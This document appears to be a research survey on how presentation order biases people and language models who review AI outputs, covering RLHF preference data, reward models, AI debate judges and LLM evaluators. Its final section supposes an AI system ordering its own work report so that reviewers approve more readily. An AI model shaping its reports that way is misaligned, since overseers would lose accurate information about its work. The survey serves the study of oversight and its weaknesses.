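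Nourani's students faced a different problem because they had to decide what to check. To confirm a search result they had to open videos and watch them, and they could stop whenever they felt sure. A student who trusted the tool could leave out videos that would have exposed its mistakes. The other experiments put every output in front of the person and asked for a decision about it, which leaves less room for a first impression to influence what people see. (In all of them, people saw the AI's answer before forming their own, which can itself act as an anchor.)

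An announced update may also weaken the effect of earlier outputs, since a reviewer is right to give them less weight once the system has changed. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that this is why the first session had so little influence on the second. But impressions of an assistant can carry over from one task to the next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use the same simulated assistant for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. People who rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next.

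Biswas and colleagues regard this as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since people might reasonably expect a system that answers questions well to plan well too. If the same rate applied to Pesenti's participants, a 40-point gap in their beliefs after the first session would shrink to 12 points by the start of the second. They would then have plenty of time to lose most of the remaining gap over forty more photographs.

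People may lose it slowly, however. Biswas and colleagues also found that after each right or wrong answer, people changed their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. Reacting too weakly to every output does not by itself make order matter, as the weighted form of Bayes' rule showed earlier, but it makes a person's initial expectation last longer. This may help explain why Beck's participants differed according to their prior attitudes and not the first three suggestions.

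The size of the experiments matters as well. For a simple comparison of two groups with *n* people in each, the smallest difference that researchers have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations

The smallest effect that Nourani's and Honeycutt's experiments could reliably detect, with groups of 50 to 60 people, was a little over half a standard deviation. It was about 0.36 standard deviations for Pesenti's groups of about 120 and 0.11 for Beck's groups of nearly 1,400. Honeycutt's experiment could therefore easily have missed an effect as large as the one Nourani found, so the two results do not really contradict each other. Nourani's result was also close to the limit of what such a small experiment can detect, and significant results from small experiments tend to exaggerate the true effect.

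Pesenti's five-point gap is about half a standard deviation, because people varied little in how much they agreed with wrong boxes. In standard deviations, the gap is as large as Nourani's effect, but it is small in practical terms and appeared only on the 8 of 40 photographs that were hard and had wrong boxes. Beck's experiment gives strong evidence against any sizeable average effect on its own task, but the start it tested was only three suggestions long.

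Other research on the timing of errors is also divided. *When Algorithms Err* reports two experiments on people who used a predictive algorithm. According to a summary by Nourani and colleagues, early errors reduced people's reliance on the algorithm, while late errors did so only temporarily. In an experiment by Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), 208 people assessed 14 legal cases with advice from an algorithm, and their trust fell after both early and late errors. Research on robots has found that late failures do more damage than early ones in some cases, and that severe early errors do more damage in others.

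Part of this disagreement may come from when researchers measure trust. Someone who rates a system right after a late error has seen no good outputs since the error, while someone who saw the same error early has seen many. As in Miller and Campbell's mock trial, the delay before the rating can determine whether the start or the end of the sequence seems to matter more.

Showing people a system's faults first can also make them rely on it less than intended. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked people to examine an AI system's performance critically, hoping to teach them when to rely on it. The 234 participants instead relied on it less, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses early. The experiment was not designed to test order, so this is only one explanation.

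### Approving what an AI agent does

Participants in these experiments judged search results, figures and boxes, and their mistakes had no consequences beyond the experiment. None of the experiments involved AI agents, which carry out actions such as editing files or sending messages, sometimes only after a person approves them. The results therefore do not show whether a run of harmless requests makes people more likely to approve a harmful one.

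The argument about checking still suggests that the agent's record should make little difference to the person's decision if she can see exactly what an action will do. The record should matter more if she cannot, as with a long command in a programming language she barely knows, because she is then like someone looking at a badly blurred face.

Harmful requests may also be much rarer than the errors in these experiments. After 200 harmless requests, the formula gives odds of 201 to 1 that the next one is harmless. A vague doubt with a likelihood ratio of 1/2 lowers them to about 100 to 1, so the reviewer would be right to think the action is probably safe. But if approving a harmful action is 1,000 times as bad as stopping to check, even a 1% chance of harm makes checking worthwhile, and she would be wrong to skip the check because of the good record.

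## Order when people compare AI answers or judge AI debates

Besides approving or rejecting single outputs, people often compare two answers from an AI system and say which is better. Developers use these choices to train the system, so an order effect in the comparisons can change how the system later behaves.

### How comparisons become a reward model

During training, an AI system produces far more answers than people could ever compare. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict people's choices and use its scores instead. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each answer a score and assumes that only the difference between the scores matters:

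P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, an answer with a lead of 1 wins 73% of the time, and one with a lead of 2 wins 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the rater's choice. It is 0.31 if the model gave the winner a lead of 1, and 1.31 if it gave the loser that lead.

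This formula ignores the order of the answers. A rater's position bias needs one more term:

P(second answer chosen) = logistic(quality of second − quality of first + *b*)

Raters favour the answer they read second if *b* is positive and the one they read first if it is negative. A *b* of 0.5 has the same effect as raising the second answer's quality by 0.5.

### How large the bias is

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, gives a rough idea of the size of *b*. Three to five people usually compared each pair of answers. They rated each answer separately, then said which one was slightly better, better or much better. They could not call a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts on each pair. The second answer won 41.6% of the comparisons, the first won 36.5%, and the rest averaged out to a tie.

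Excluding ties, the second answer won 53.3% of the time. If the two answers in every pair were equally good, *b* would be the logarithm of 41.6/36.5, or about 0.13.

A bias of this size matters mostly in close comparisons. Moving an answer from first to second place raises its chance of winning from 47% to 53% if the answers are equally good, but only from 87% to 89% if it is better by 2. In the data, too, most of the difference between the two positions comes from verdicts of "slightly better", which went to the second answer in 18.5% of comparisons and to the first in 14.8%.

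The estimate of 0.13 could be too low. Suppose the second answer was better by 2 in half the pairs and worse by 2 in the other half. Quality would still be balanced overall, but *b* would have to be about 0.31 to produce the same result, because few of these comparisons would be close enough for position to change the choice.

The estimate of *b* could also be too high, because the second answers may have been better. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that stronger AI models may have written more of them, or that the raters may have shown a recency effect. The separate ratings also favour the second answer, which was rated more helpful in 39.3% of pairs, compared with 33.9% for the first. Better second answers would explain this, but the raters could see both answers when they gave these ratings, so position may have influenced the ratings too. The data cannot separate the two explanations,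 and the true *b* could be zero.

A recency effect here would be the opposite of the advantage of being listed first on a ballot, perhaps because these raters had to assess both answers before choosing.

### Why random order helps

Most reward models score one answer at a time, and the answer's position in the comparison is not an input. If developers randomise the order, each answer gains from the bias about as often as it loses. Two equally good answers then each win half the time, whatever *b* is.

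Random order still leaves a small distortion when one answer is better. Suppose answer A is better by 1 and *b* is 0.13. A wins 75.6% of the time when shown second and 70.5% when shown first, an average of 73.0%. Without any bias it would win 73.1%, so the reward model learns a lead of 0.996 instead of 1. Even if *b* were 1, the model would learn a lead of 0.80. With random order, a strong bias therefore shrinks the learned gap between good and bad answers but does not reverse their ranking.

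The result is different if the order depends on where the answers came from. Suppose a developer always shows the old system's answer first and the new system's second. If the answers are equally good, the new system still wins 53% of the time. The reward model can't account for position, so it gives higher scores to whatever distinguishes the new system's answers, such as longer paragraphs or a friendlier tone. If the new system is worse by 0.1, the reward model still rates it 0.03 higher than the old one.

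The error is smaller when order is less strongly correlated with source. If the new system's answers come second in 70% of pairs, the false lead is about 0.4 × 0.13, or 0.05. Adding more comparisons would only make the reward model's estimate of this false lead more precise.

Training can then magnify the mistake. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use a standard formula for an AI system trained to get high scores without moving too far from its starting point. An error in the difference between two scores multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by:

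e^(error / λ)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting point. When λ is 0.1, an error of 0.13 makes the odds of the system giving the favoured answer rather than the other one 3.7 times as high.

Both explanations proposed for the NVIDIA data could be true. If stronger models wrote more of the second answers and raters also favoured whichever answer came second, the labels would exaggerate how much better the stronger models were.

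Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also trained models that read both answers together and state which is better. For these models, they added a copy of each pair with the answers in reverse order and the label changed to match. This stops the models from learning that the second answer usually wins, but it does not correct the raters' mistakes. If a rater chose an answer only because it came second, that answer comes first in the swapped copy but is still labelled the winner.

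### An evaluator that favoured the first reply

A model that reads two answers together can also develop a position bias that did not come from the raters. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the paper that missed such a bias. Kirin had trained a small evaluator to use a language model's internal activity, recorded as it processed two replies, to pick the one a person had preferred. The first version reported 95.2% accuracy, but the preferred reply always came first in that test.

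Kirin repeated the test on 8,552 pairs. The evaluator was right 94.9% of the time when the preferred reply came first and 19.2% of the time when it came second. For about three quarters of the pairs, it picked the first reply it was shown in both orders. Averaging the evaluator's scores over the two orders gave an accuracy of only 64.7%.

The evaluator gives a positive score to pick the first reply and a negative score to pick the second. On average, its bias towards the first reply added 1.26 to the score. If the content of a pair favours the preferred reply by 0.5, putting that reply first gives a score of 0.5 + 1.26 = 1.76, and the evaluator picks correctly. Putting it second gives −0.5 + 1.26 = 0.76, so the evaluator wrongly picks the other reply. Half the difference between the two scores is 0.5, the value of the content alone.

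Kirin had randomised the order during training, so the bias did not come from a fixed order in the training data. The bias was strongest after the second of five rounds of training and had almost disappeared by the fourth. Choosing the version that scored best on the one-sided test meant choosing the most biased one, which scored 95%. As the bias faded, accuracy on that test fell to about 63%, although accuracy averaged over both orders rose slightly.

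The first version of the paper included a check on order, in which Kirin swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found that the scores moved in opposite directions, as they should. But the scores in the example above, 1.76 and 0.76, would also pass this check, because they respond correctly to content and the constant 1.26 in both does not affect the result.

### Shifts that raters share

Randomising the order within each pair also doesn't control for what raters saw in earlier pairs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that long exposure to distressing material could change which answers raters prefer, for example by making immediate emotional reassurance more attractive. If many raters work under similar conditions, their preferences might shift in the same direction.

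In one of their illustrations, 20% of comparisons come from raters in such a state, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the reassuring answer. This raises the overall preference for that answer by 3 points. If the preference starts at 50%, the reward model learns to score the reassuring answer about 0.12 too high relative to the other, which is close to the advantage an answer might get from being shown second in the NVIDIA data. Averaging over more raters does not remove the error, because the average itself has shifted.

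This is only a hypothesis, and the numbers are invented. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that most evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and that little is known about people who compare answers. They propose checking whether raters' preferences change with time on the task or after many distressing prompts. The hypothesis would lose support if raters' choices stayed stable after controlling for the topic, the instructions and the AI models.

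### Asking a person to judge a debate

Comparing answers works poorly when the rater can't tell which one is right. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate to help the rater. Two AI systems defend different answers and criticise each other's arguments, then a person picks the winner, which receives a reward in training. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so the systems learn to argue for the truth.

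The judge's decision determines the reward, so an order effect could again reward the wrong behaviour. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a large order effect. The researchers had language models write debates about four short detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The sides took turns speaking, three times each, to set out facts, make their arguments and answer their opponents. The 369 judges each read one debate but not the original story, and earned a small bonus for choosing the right side.

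The judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The difference was larger among the 72 judges whose debates contained no deliberate manipulation, who were right 75% and 32% of the time, respectively.

The study was designed mainly to test manipulation. In most debates, one side used a technique such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or faulty logic. On average, these techniques moved judgements 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. That figure is half the difference between a side's results when it used the technique and its results when its opponent did. Measured the same way, the apparent effect of speaking first is about 11 points.

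### Did speaking first cause the difference?

Liu and colleagues say they balanced the speaking order to measure its effect separately from other factors, but they balanced it only across stories. The true side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so no judge saw the same story with the order reversed.

The appendix shows which stories were which. Readers of the full stories voted on a website on who was guilty, and the third column below shows the culprit's share of the votes for the two suspects in the debate. The fourth column shows how many of six language models chose correctly after reading the debate without manipulation. The last column gives the accuracy of the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed, because the paper reports accuracy by story only for them.

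| Story | Side that spoke first | Guilty votes for the culprit | Language models right | Debate judges right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | True | 84% | 3 of 6 | 72% |
| The Diamond Necklace | True | 53% | 2 of 6 | 66% |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | False | 86% | 5 of 6 | 51% |
| The Missing Briefcase | False | 58% | 3 of 6 | 29% |

Accuracy was highest for the two stories with the true side first. But there are only six ways to pick two stories out of four, so this result would have a one-in-six chance even if order had no effect. The researchers got a much smaller probability, below one in a thousand, by treating the 369 judges as separate tests of order. Order varied only between stories, however, so the judges were separate tests only of how people react to particular debates.

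Accuracy can also differ between stories by as much as the supposed order effect. The true side spoke second in both the trophy and briefcase stories, yet accuracy differed by 22 points, about the same as the overall gap between the true side speaking first and speaking second.

The debates differed in the kind of evidence they contained. In the necklace story, the culprit's pointed heels had left marks in a carpet. In that story, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who didn't. Judges rarely mentioned physical evidence in the two stories where the true side spoke second. Those debates may have been harder because they lacked a clear clue, regardless of which side spoke first.

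Two comparisons support an order effect. Readers of the full stories did not find the first pair easier, since the culprit's average share of the votes was 68% there and 72% in the second pair. The language models did worse on the first pair, choosing correctly 5 times out of 12 compared with 8 on the second. Neither comparison is decisive, because the readers had information that the judges lacked and language models used as judges have their own position biases. An order effect is plausible, but the experiment cannot establish how much of the 22-point gap it caused. To find out, the researchers would have to show the same debates to new judges with the sides swapped.

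If order caused the whole gap, *b* in the formula for comparing answers would be about −0.45, more than three times as large as the estimate from the NVIDIA data and in the opposite direction. The true side's advantage in quality would be only 0.08. Without any order effect, judges would have been right about 52% of the time, so randomising the order would make the contest fair but leave the judges close to guessing.

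### The advantage of speaking last

In theory, the second speaker should have the advantage. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses a simple debate in which two systems take turns revealing true facts to a judge, who updates correctly on each fact but ignores why the speaker chose it. The second speaker does at least as well as it would by going first, because it can choose a reply after seeing what the first has said, while the first has to allow for every possible reply.

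One kind of question they discuss gives the last speaker an enormous advantage. Suppose a lamp is on if an odd number of its three switches are up. The judge thinks each switch has only a 1% chance of being up, so she starts out 3% confident that the lamp is on. In fact, all three switches are up, so the lamp is on. Each debater may reveal one fact.

In this example, the debater who speaks last wins, even though neither debater lies. If the debater defending the true answer speaks last, she reveals that one switch is up, and the judge ends up 98% confident in her answer. If she speaks first and reveals the same fact, her opponent reveals that a second switch is up, and the judge's confidence in her answer falls to 1%. She would do slightly better to mention something irrelevant instead, which would leave the judge's confidence at 3%.

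The advantage disappears when the facts are independent of each other given the right answer. Each fact then multiplies the judge's odds by its own likelihood ratio, as in the reviewer's ten summaries, so both debaters should use their strongest facts whatever the opponent says. In the lamp example, by contrast, the meaning of each switch depends on the others, so a reply can reverse the effect of an earlier fact.

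Kovařík and Carey propose using the difference between the judge's final beliefs in the two orders as a warning sign. If the judge ends at 3% in one order and 98% in the other, at least one of those beliefs must be wrong by 47 points or more, so developers could detect a bad debate without knowing the right answer. Randomising the order would not fix such a debate, because the verdict would still depend on who spoke last.

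The absence of a difference is less informative, because the judge can be wrong in both orders. Suppose one debater has to show that all ten parts of a machine work but has time to mention only one. The judge will remain doubtful in either order, even if the machine works perfectly.

This theory is compatible with the result of Liu and colleagues, because the last speaker has an advantage only if it is free to respond. In their debates, each side followed a plan, fixed in advance, that set which points it would make and which of the opponent's claims it would answer. Speaking last therefore offered little strategic benefit, while speaking first may still have influenced how judges understood the case. Kovařík and Carey mention that anchoring and framing could favour the first speaker in real debates.

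*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found an advantage for the second debater when the two spoke in turn. The questions were subjective, so the result concerns who won, not whether the judge was right. The direction of the effect may depend on how freely the debaters can answer each other, but no experiment has varied this while keeping the arguments and judges the same.

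### Can judges correct themselves?

Debate can help people even if they are sensitive to order. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided the second speaker's advantage by having both debaters write their arguments at the same time in each round. They also prepared two versions of every debate, with the arguments in opposite orders.

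The debates covered little-known facts about science and technology. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate about them and then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison condition, a single AI system argued for one of the statements and judges could ask it questions. Accuracy in that condition went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

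Because the researchers balanced the order, a general preference for the first or last argument would not explain the improvement. However, the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had recruited about half of them for having a mistaken belief about the topic. A debate that only made people doubt their first answer and guess again would have raised accuracy to 50%, which could account for about 9 of the 16 points. The comparison condition started near 50%, so it could not have improved in this way.

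Combining judges' verdicts gave better results. The accuracy of majority votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and reached 65.3% when more confident judges had more weight. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

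## How a review can be arranged so that order matters less

Review organisers can balance the order, as Carro and colleagues did with their debates. This makes the group's result fairer but does not make any single reviewer less sensitive to order.

### Using more than one order

Suppose four reviewers read the same ten contract summaries and rate the system from 0 to 100. Each approves it if her rating is at least 65. Without an order effect, they would give 56, 74, 61 and 69, so two would approve. Now suppose all four show a recency effect, which adds 10 points when the bad summaries come first and subtracts 10 when they come last. If everyone sees the bad summaries first, all four approve the system. If everyone sees them last, nobody does. The table shows what happens when two reviewers get each order.

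| Reviewer | Rating without an order effect | Bad summaries | Rating she gives | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | First | 66 | Approve |
| 2 | 74 | First | 84 | Approve |
| 3 | 61 | Last | 51 | Reject |
| 4 | 69 | Last | 59 | Reject |

The average is 65, the same as it would be without an order effect. But reviewer 1 has approved a system she would otherwise have rejected, and reviewer 4 has done the opposite. Using both orders has removed the order effect from the average but not from the individual judgements. That is good enough if the firm acts on the average, but not if it acts on one reviewer's verdict.

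Wang and Pananjady point out that a random order is fair over many competitions, but each competition has only one order, so a skater drawn to go first is not compensated for the disadvantage. Rotating the order of names across ballots avoids this problem because all the versions count towards the same election.

The two orders also give an estimate of the order effect. The first pair averages 75 and the second 55, a gap of 20 points, which matches the true effect here only by luck because there are so few reviewers. If reviewers 2 and 4 had seen the bad summaries first, the gap would have been 33 points, and if they had seen them last, it would have been 7. The overall average would have been 65 either way, so four reviewers can balance an order effect but are too few to measure it. A firm would need about 100 reviewers for each order to detect a gap of eight points, like the one among the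 physicians, if ratings have a standard deviation of 20. Balancing alone doubles the cost for a firm that would otherwise use one reviewer per system, though it could use both orders for only a sample of its reviews.

Balancing cancels the effect of order exactly only if order affects everyone equally. In Sarnoff's card experiment, about a quarter of people were strongly sensitive to order. If only one of the four reviewers is sensitive, and order raises or lowers her rating by 20 points, the group's average will be 5 points too high or too low. With more reviewers, such errors are more likely to cancel out.

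When several people review the same long queue, each should see the items in a different order. If they all see the same order, they share the same bias, and averaging their scores cannot remove it, as with the translation scores that Mathur and colleagues studied.

### Correcting scores afterwards

Judges who score contestants one after another could revise their cautious early marks once they know the range of quality, but Wang and Pananjady warn that a judge who favours a late contestant could then lower the rivals' marks. If judges instead scored everyone at the end, they would have to remember every performance and might favour the ones they remembered best.

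Wang and Pananjady's own method lets the judges score as usual and corrects the ranking afterwards. It assumes that judges follow the rule described earlier, in which the item in place *t* gets a score of *r*/(*t* + 1) if it ranks *r* among the items so far, plus some random error. The algorithm works backwards from the score to the rank:

1. Take the items in the order in which the judge saw them.
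2. For each item, find the whole number *r*, from 1 to *t*, that brings *r*/(*t* + 1) closest to its score.
3. Insert the item at place *r* in a list that runs from worst to best.

Suppose five circles get scores of 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.33, in that order. Sorting them by score would rank the last circle smallest. The algorithm instead treats 0.33 as 2/6, meaning second smallest of five, and places the last circle just above the first. This ranking is correct if the judge scored each circle by its rank among those seen so far. Random error in the scores causes mistakes in the ranking, but Wang and Pananjady prove that when all orders are equally likely, the average mistake is at most proportional to the size of the error. No other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

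Real judges usually know something about the range of items before they start. A second version of the algorithm therefore treats them as if they had already seen some number of items, and the higher that number, the less it changes the ranking. Wang and Pananjady tested this on their three experiments with circles. When workers saw five circles in all possible orders, the raw scores already ranked them well, and the algorithm made the ranking worse by correcting too much. With ten circles, it beat the raw scores if it assumed that workers had already seen five or ten circles before starting, but did badly if it assumed they had seen none. It also improved the ranking in the experiment designed to make people score two circles the wrong way round.

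Using the method requires an estimate of how much each judge already knows. Wang and Pananjady suggest getting it from tests with known answers, or by choosing the value that makes two judges of the same sequence agree most closely. The method does not correct for contrast with the previous item. It also produces only a ranking, so a reviewer cannot use it to determine which systems meet a fixed standard. Wang and Pananjady recommend it as an aid, for example to identify job candidates whose corrected rank differs from their raw score so that they can be discussed again. For large marking jobs that change little from year to year, they consider a simpler method effective: mixing in essays with known marks and telling the markers when they drift.

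### One judgement at the end, and warnings

Asking for a judgement after every item encourages recency, and the belief-adjustment model predicts that a single judgement at the end can produce primacy instead. A recent experiment by Wojciechowski and colleagues, described in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026), shows how much this choice can matter. In the experiment, 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, read simplified versions of real criminal cases, each with one part that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence. They rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10, either only at the end or after the first part as well.

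When participants rated guilt only once, the average was 5.38 if the incriminating part came last and 4.54 if it came first, a gap of 0.84 points. The gap was 1.77 when they also gave a rating in the middle. Leaving out the extra question roughly halved the recency effect without turning it into primacy. This takes almost no effort, but the organiser loses the record of how each reviewer's opinion changed.

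Telling people to wait before judging is less effective. In a 2005 study cited by Bessis and colleagues, Costabile and Klein told mock jurors to withhold judgement until they had all the evidence, but incriminating evidence was still more likely to lead to a guilty verdict when it came late. Costabile and Klein thought this was because jurors remembered the late evidence better, which an instruction to keep an open mind would not change. Teaching people about the task also did not remove the recency effect in the 1993 experiments.

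A warning may work better if it changes what people do. For example, Anderson and Hubert removed or reversed primacy by telling people to expect a memory test. Telling people about changes to the system may also help. Pesenti and colleagues suggested that people's first session had so little influence on their second because an update had been announced.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

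A reviewer who sees an AI system's answer together with the case may interpret everything else in light of that answer. She can avoid this by recording her own judgement before she sees it. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this with 278 people in the United States, who rated four products sold on Amazon. They rated each product three times: after reading its description, after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews, and after reading the other.

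The summary moved people's opinions by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, but by only about 0.4 when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either place. People therefore relied less on the summary once they had read the reviews and stated an opinion. This was partly sensible, because the researchers had made half the summaries contradict the reviews.

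*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) compared the two arrangements in radiology. Some participants saw the AI system's findings at the start, while others first made a provisional decision. Deciding first did not make the task take longer, so the remedy may not slow reviews down. But those who decided first found the AI's advice less useful, which is a drawback if the advice is good.

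*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested another remedy for anchoring on AI advice, which was giving people more time to decide. The researchers always showed the AI's prediction with the case and varied the time allowed. In the first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a course. During practice, the researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose examples that matched this figure. In the main task, the researchers reversed eight of the AI's predictions to make them wrong. People disagreed with these 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The trend was only just statistically significant.

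The second experiment had 479 participants. People working alone were right 61.9% of the time and the AI about 60%, while the four groups who saw its predictions scored between 61.0% and 61.9%. The predictions did harm in cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence. People alone were right in 61.8% of these cases, compared with 36% to 38% in three of the groups that saw the predictions. The fourth group, which had 25 seconds for each of these cases and knew that the AI's confidence was low, was right in 43.8%. Extra time made little difference when people didn't know the AI's confidence was low.

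Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects that this behaviour was not a bias. The researchers had told people that the AI was 85% accurate, and people who believe that should usually follow it. Suppose someone who is right 62% of the time disagrees with the AI, and that their mistakes are independent. The odds that the AI is the one who is right are:

(0.85 / 0.15) / (0.62 / 0.38) = 3.5 to 1

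With the AI's real accuracy of 60%, the odds are about 0.9 to 1, so neither answer is clearly the better guess. Collins also notes that whatever made people follow fewer wrong predictions also made them follow fewer right ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

Collins seems to be right that people behaved reasonably given what they had been told, but the false accuracy figure still led them to wrong answers. The obvious remedy is to give them the correct figure. Hiding the AI's answer at first can reduce accuracy if the AI is the better judge. Collins cites a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and argues that people more often give good advice too little weight than too much.

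The same question arises about *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which examines 122 low-confidence questions. Seeing the AI's answers made people more accurate on the 46 questions it had answered correctly, but not meaningfully more accurate on the other 76. People who instead answered smaller parts of each question, without seeing the AI's answers, did not show this difference. The paper treats the difference as a sign of overreliance, but any advice that people cannot fully check will help mainly when it is right.

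Some tasks have no single right answer, so AI suggestions can change the result without anyone making an obvious mistake. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 people who labelled the themes in quotations from community conversations. In the main task, about health and vaccination, the overlap between GPT-4's labels and those chosen by at least three of five people was 40% when people worked without suggestions and 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's labels first, even when they were told the labels came from AI. Use of one label, for people who based their decisions on data, rose from 4 times to 19. The suggestions did not save time.

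These labels also made GPT-4 look better than it was. Its agreement score with the human labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.47 when people had worked alone and 0.79 when they had seen its suggestions. Anyone testing a model against human labels should therefore collect at least some of them from people who have not seen the model's answers.

Recording a judgement first might also have the unwanted effect of giving more weight to an AI's answer seen afterwards. In the Polish experiment, stating an opinion halfway through made the later evidence count for more. Wang and colleagues asked everyone for a rating at every stage, so their results cannot show whether the early rating helped or whether reading the reviews first was enough.

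### Letting a model give the verdict

A language model can be sensitive to order even though it does not get tired. Bessis and colleagues gave the Polish cases to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2, and collected 720 final ratings from each. The table shows how much higher the average guilt rating was when the incriminating part came last.

| Who judged | One rating at the end | Extra rating in the middle |
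|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

GPT-5.2 was much less sensitive to order than people or GPT-4o, but all three showed a recency effect. GPT-4o also rated defendants as guiltier whenever it had to give an extra rating, whichever part came first.

Bessis and colleagues then tried telling the models to act as an impartial legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify the rating. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its order effect by 0.32 points, but telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased its order effect by 0.39 points. The other combinations of model and instruction made no reliable difference, so instructions worked little better on the models than on the jurors.

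Each trial began a new session, so the same model can rate a case in both orders without the first rating affecting the second. This gives models a practical advantage, because averaging the two ratings balances the order for every case, which would take two human reviewers. The averaged verdict can still be wrong, as it often was with Kirin's evaluator.

Models that compare two answers also have position bias. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two smaller OpenAI models choose between the same pairs of answers 50 times, across 29 tasks. GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer in 72% of the tasks. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 59%, which could be chance. When the models scored the answers separately, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so a difference in quality is unlikely to explain the preference.

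The verdicts also varied between runs, with an average of 13.6% going against the majority for that task. Yagubyan calculated that a majority vote needs 11 runs to match the verdict of all 50 runs 95% of the time. But repetition removes only random variation. Suppose two answers are equally good and a model picks the first 60% of the time. If the order stays fixed, a majority vote of 11 runs will pick the first answer 75% of the time, so repetition makes the bias worse. Yagubyan therefore recommends randomising the positions as well.

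Order can also affect a panel of models that discuss a question. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, set up debates on 798 multiple-choice questions between one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The models spoke in turn for four rounds, and the majority's final answer counted. When the stronger model spoke last, it had less influence and the panel was less accurate. Instructing the stronger model to be less agreeable recovered some of the loss. In an earlier study they cite, the models formed their views independently before reading each other's, and the views they read later had more influence. Whoever sets up such a panel therefore affects its answer by choosing the speaking order, and the direction of the effect depends on the format.

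### Who controls the order

People often do not choose the order in which they see the information they are judging. Amazon shows its AI summary before the customer reviews, and Google shows its AI overview before the search results. Wang and colleagues found that people often failed to notice the summary's influence. The summary moved their opinions more than the reviews did in 27% to 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in 15.6%. Warning people to distrust AI may not help, because many already said they trusted the reviews more. Wang and colleagues suggest showing some reviews before the summary, or linking each claim in the summary to the reviews behind it.

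Software that selects items for review also sets their order. Suppose an AI system produces 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and the software puts the outputs it is least sure about first. If 15 of the first 30 are wrong, a reviewer who does not know how the outputs were sorted will estimate the system's accuracy at 50%. Yet 65 of the remaining 70 are right, so she may reject too many of them. Shuffling the queue would prevent this, but she might run out of time before reaching the worst errors. Telling her how the outputs were sorted lets her still see the doubtful ones first and gives her a reason not to expect as many errors in the rest.

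Shuffling the queue does not change the order of points within each item. If an AI system reports on its own work and lists nine successes before one failure, every reviewer reads the successes first, wherever the report comes in the queue. Experiments have tested the order of evidence in legal cases and the placement of AI summaries. None of the experiments above let an AI system arrange its own report and then measured what reviewers approved, so the size of any effect on approvals is unknown.

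An organiser could split the report into separate findings and show them in different orders, but the report would be hard to follow if later points depend on earlier ones. A fixed layout that always puts failures first would still favour one order, but the system could not choose that order. Reviewers could also look at a sample of the system's actual work and write down their opinion of it before opening the report.
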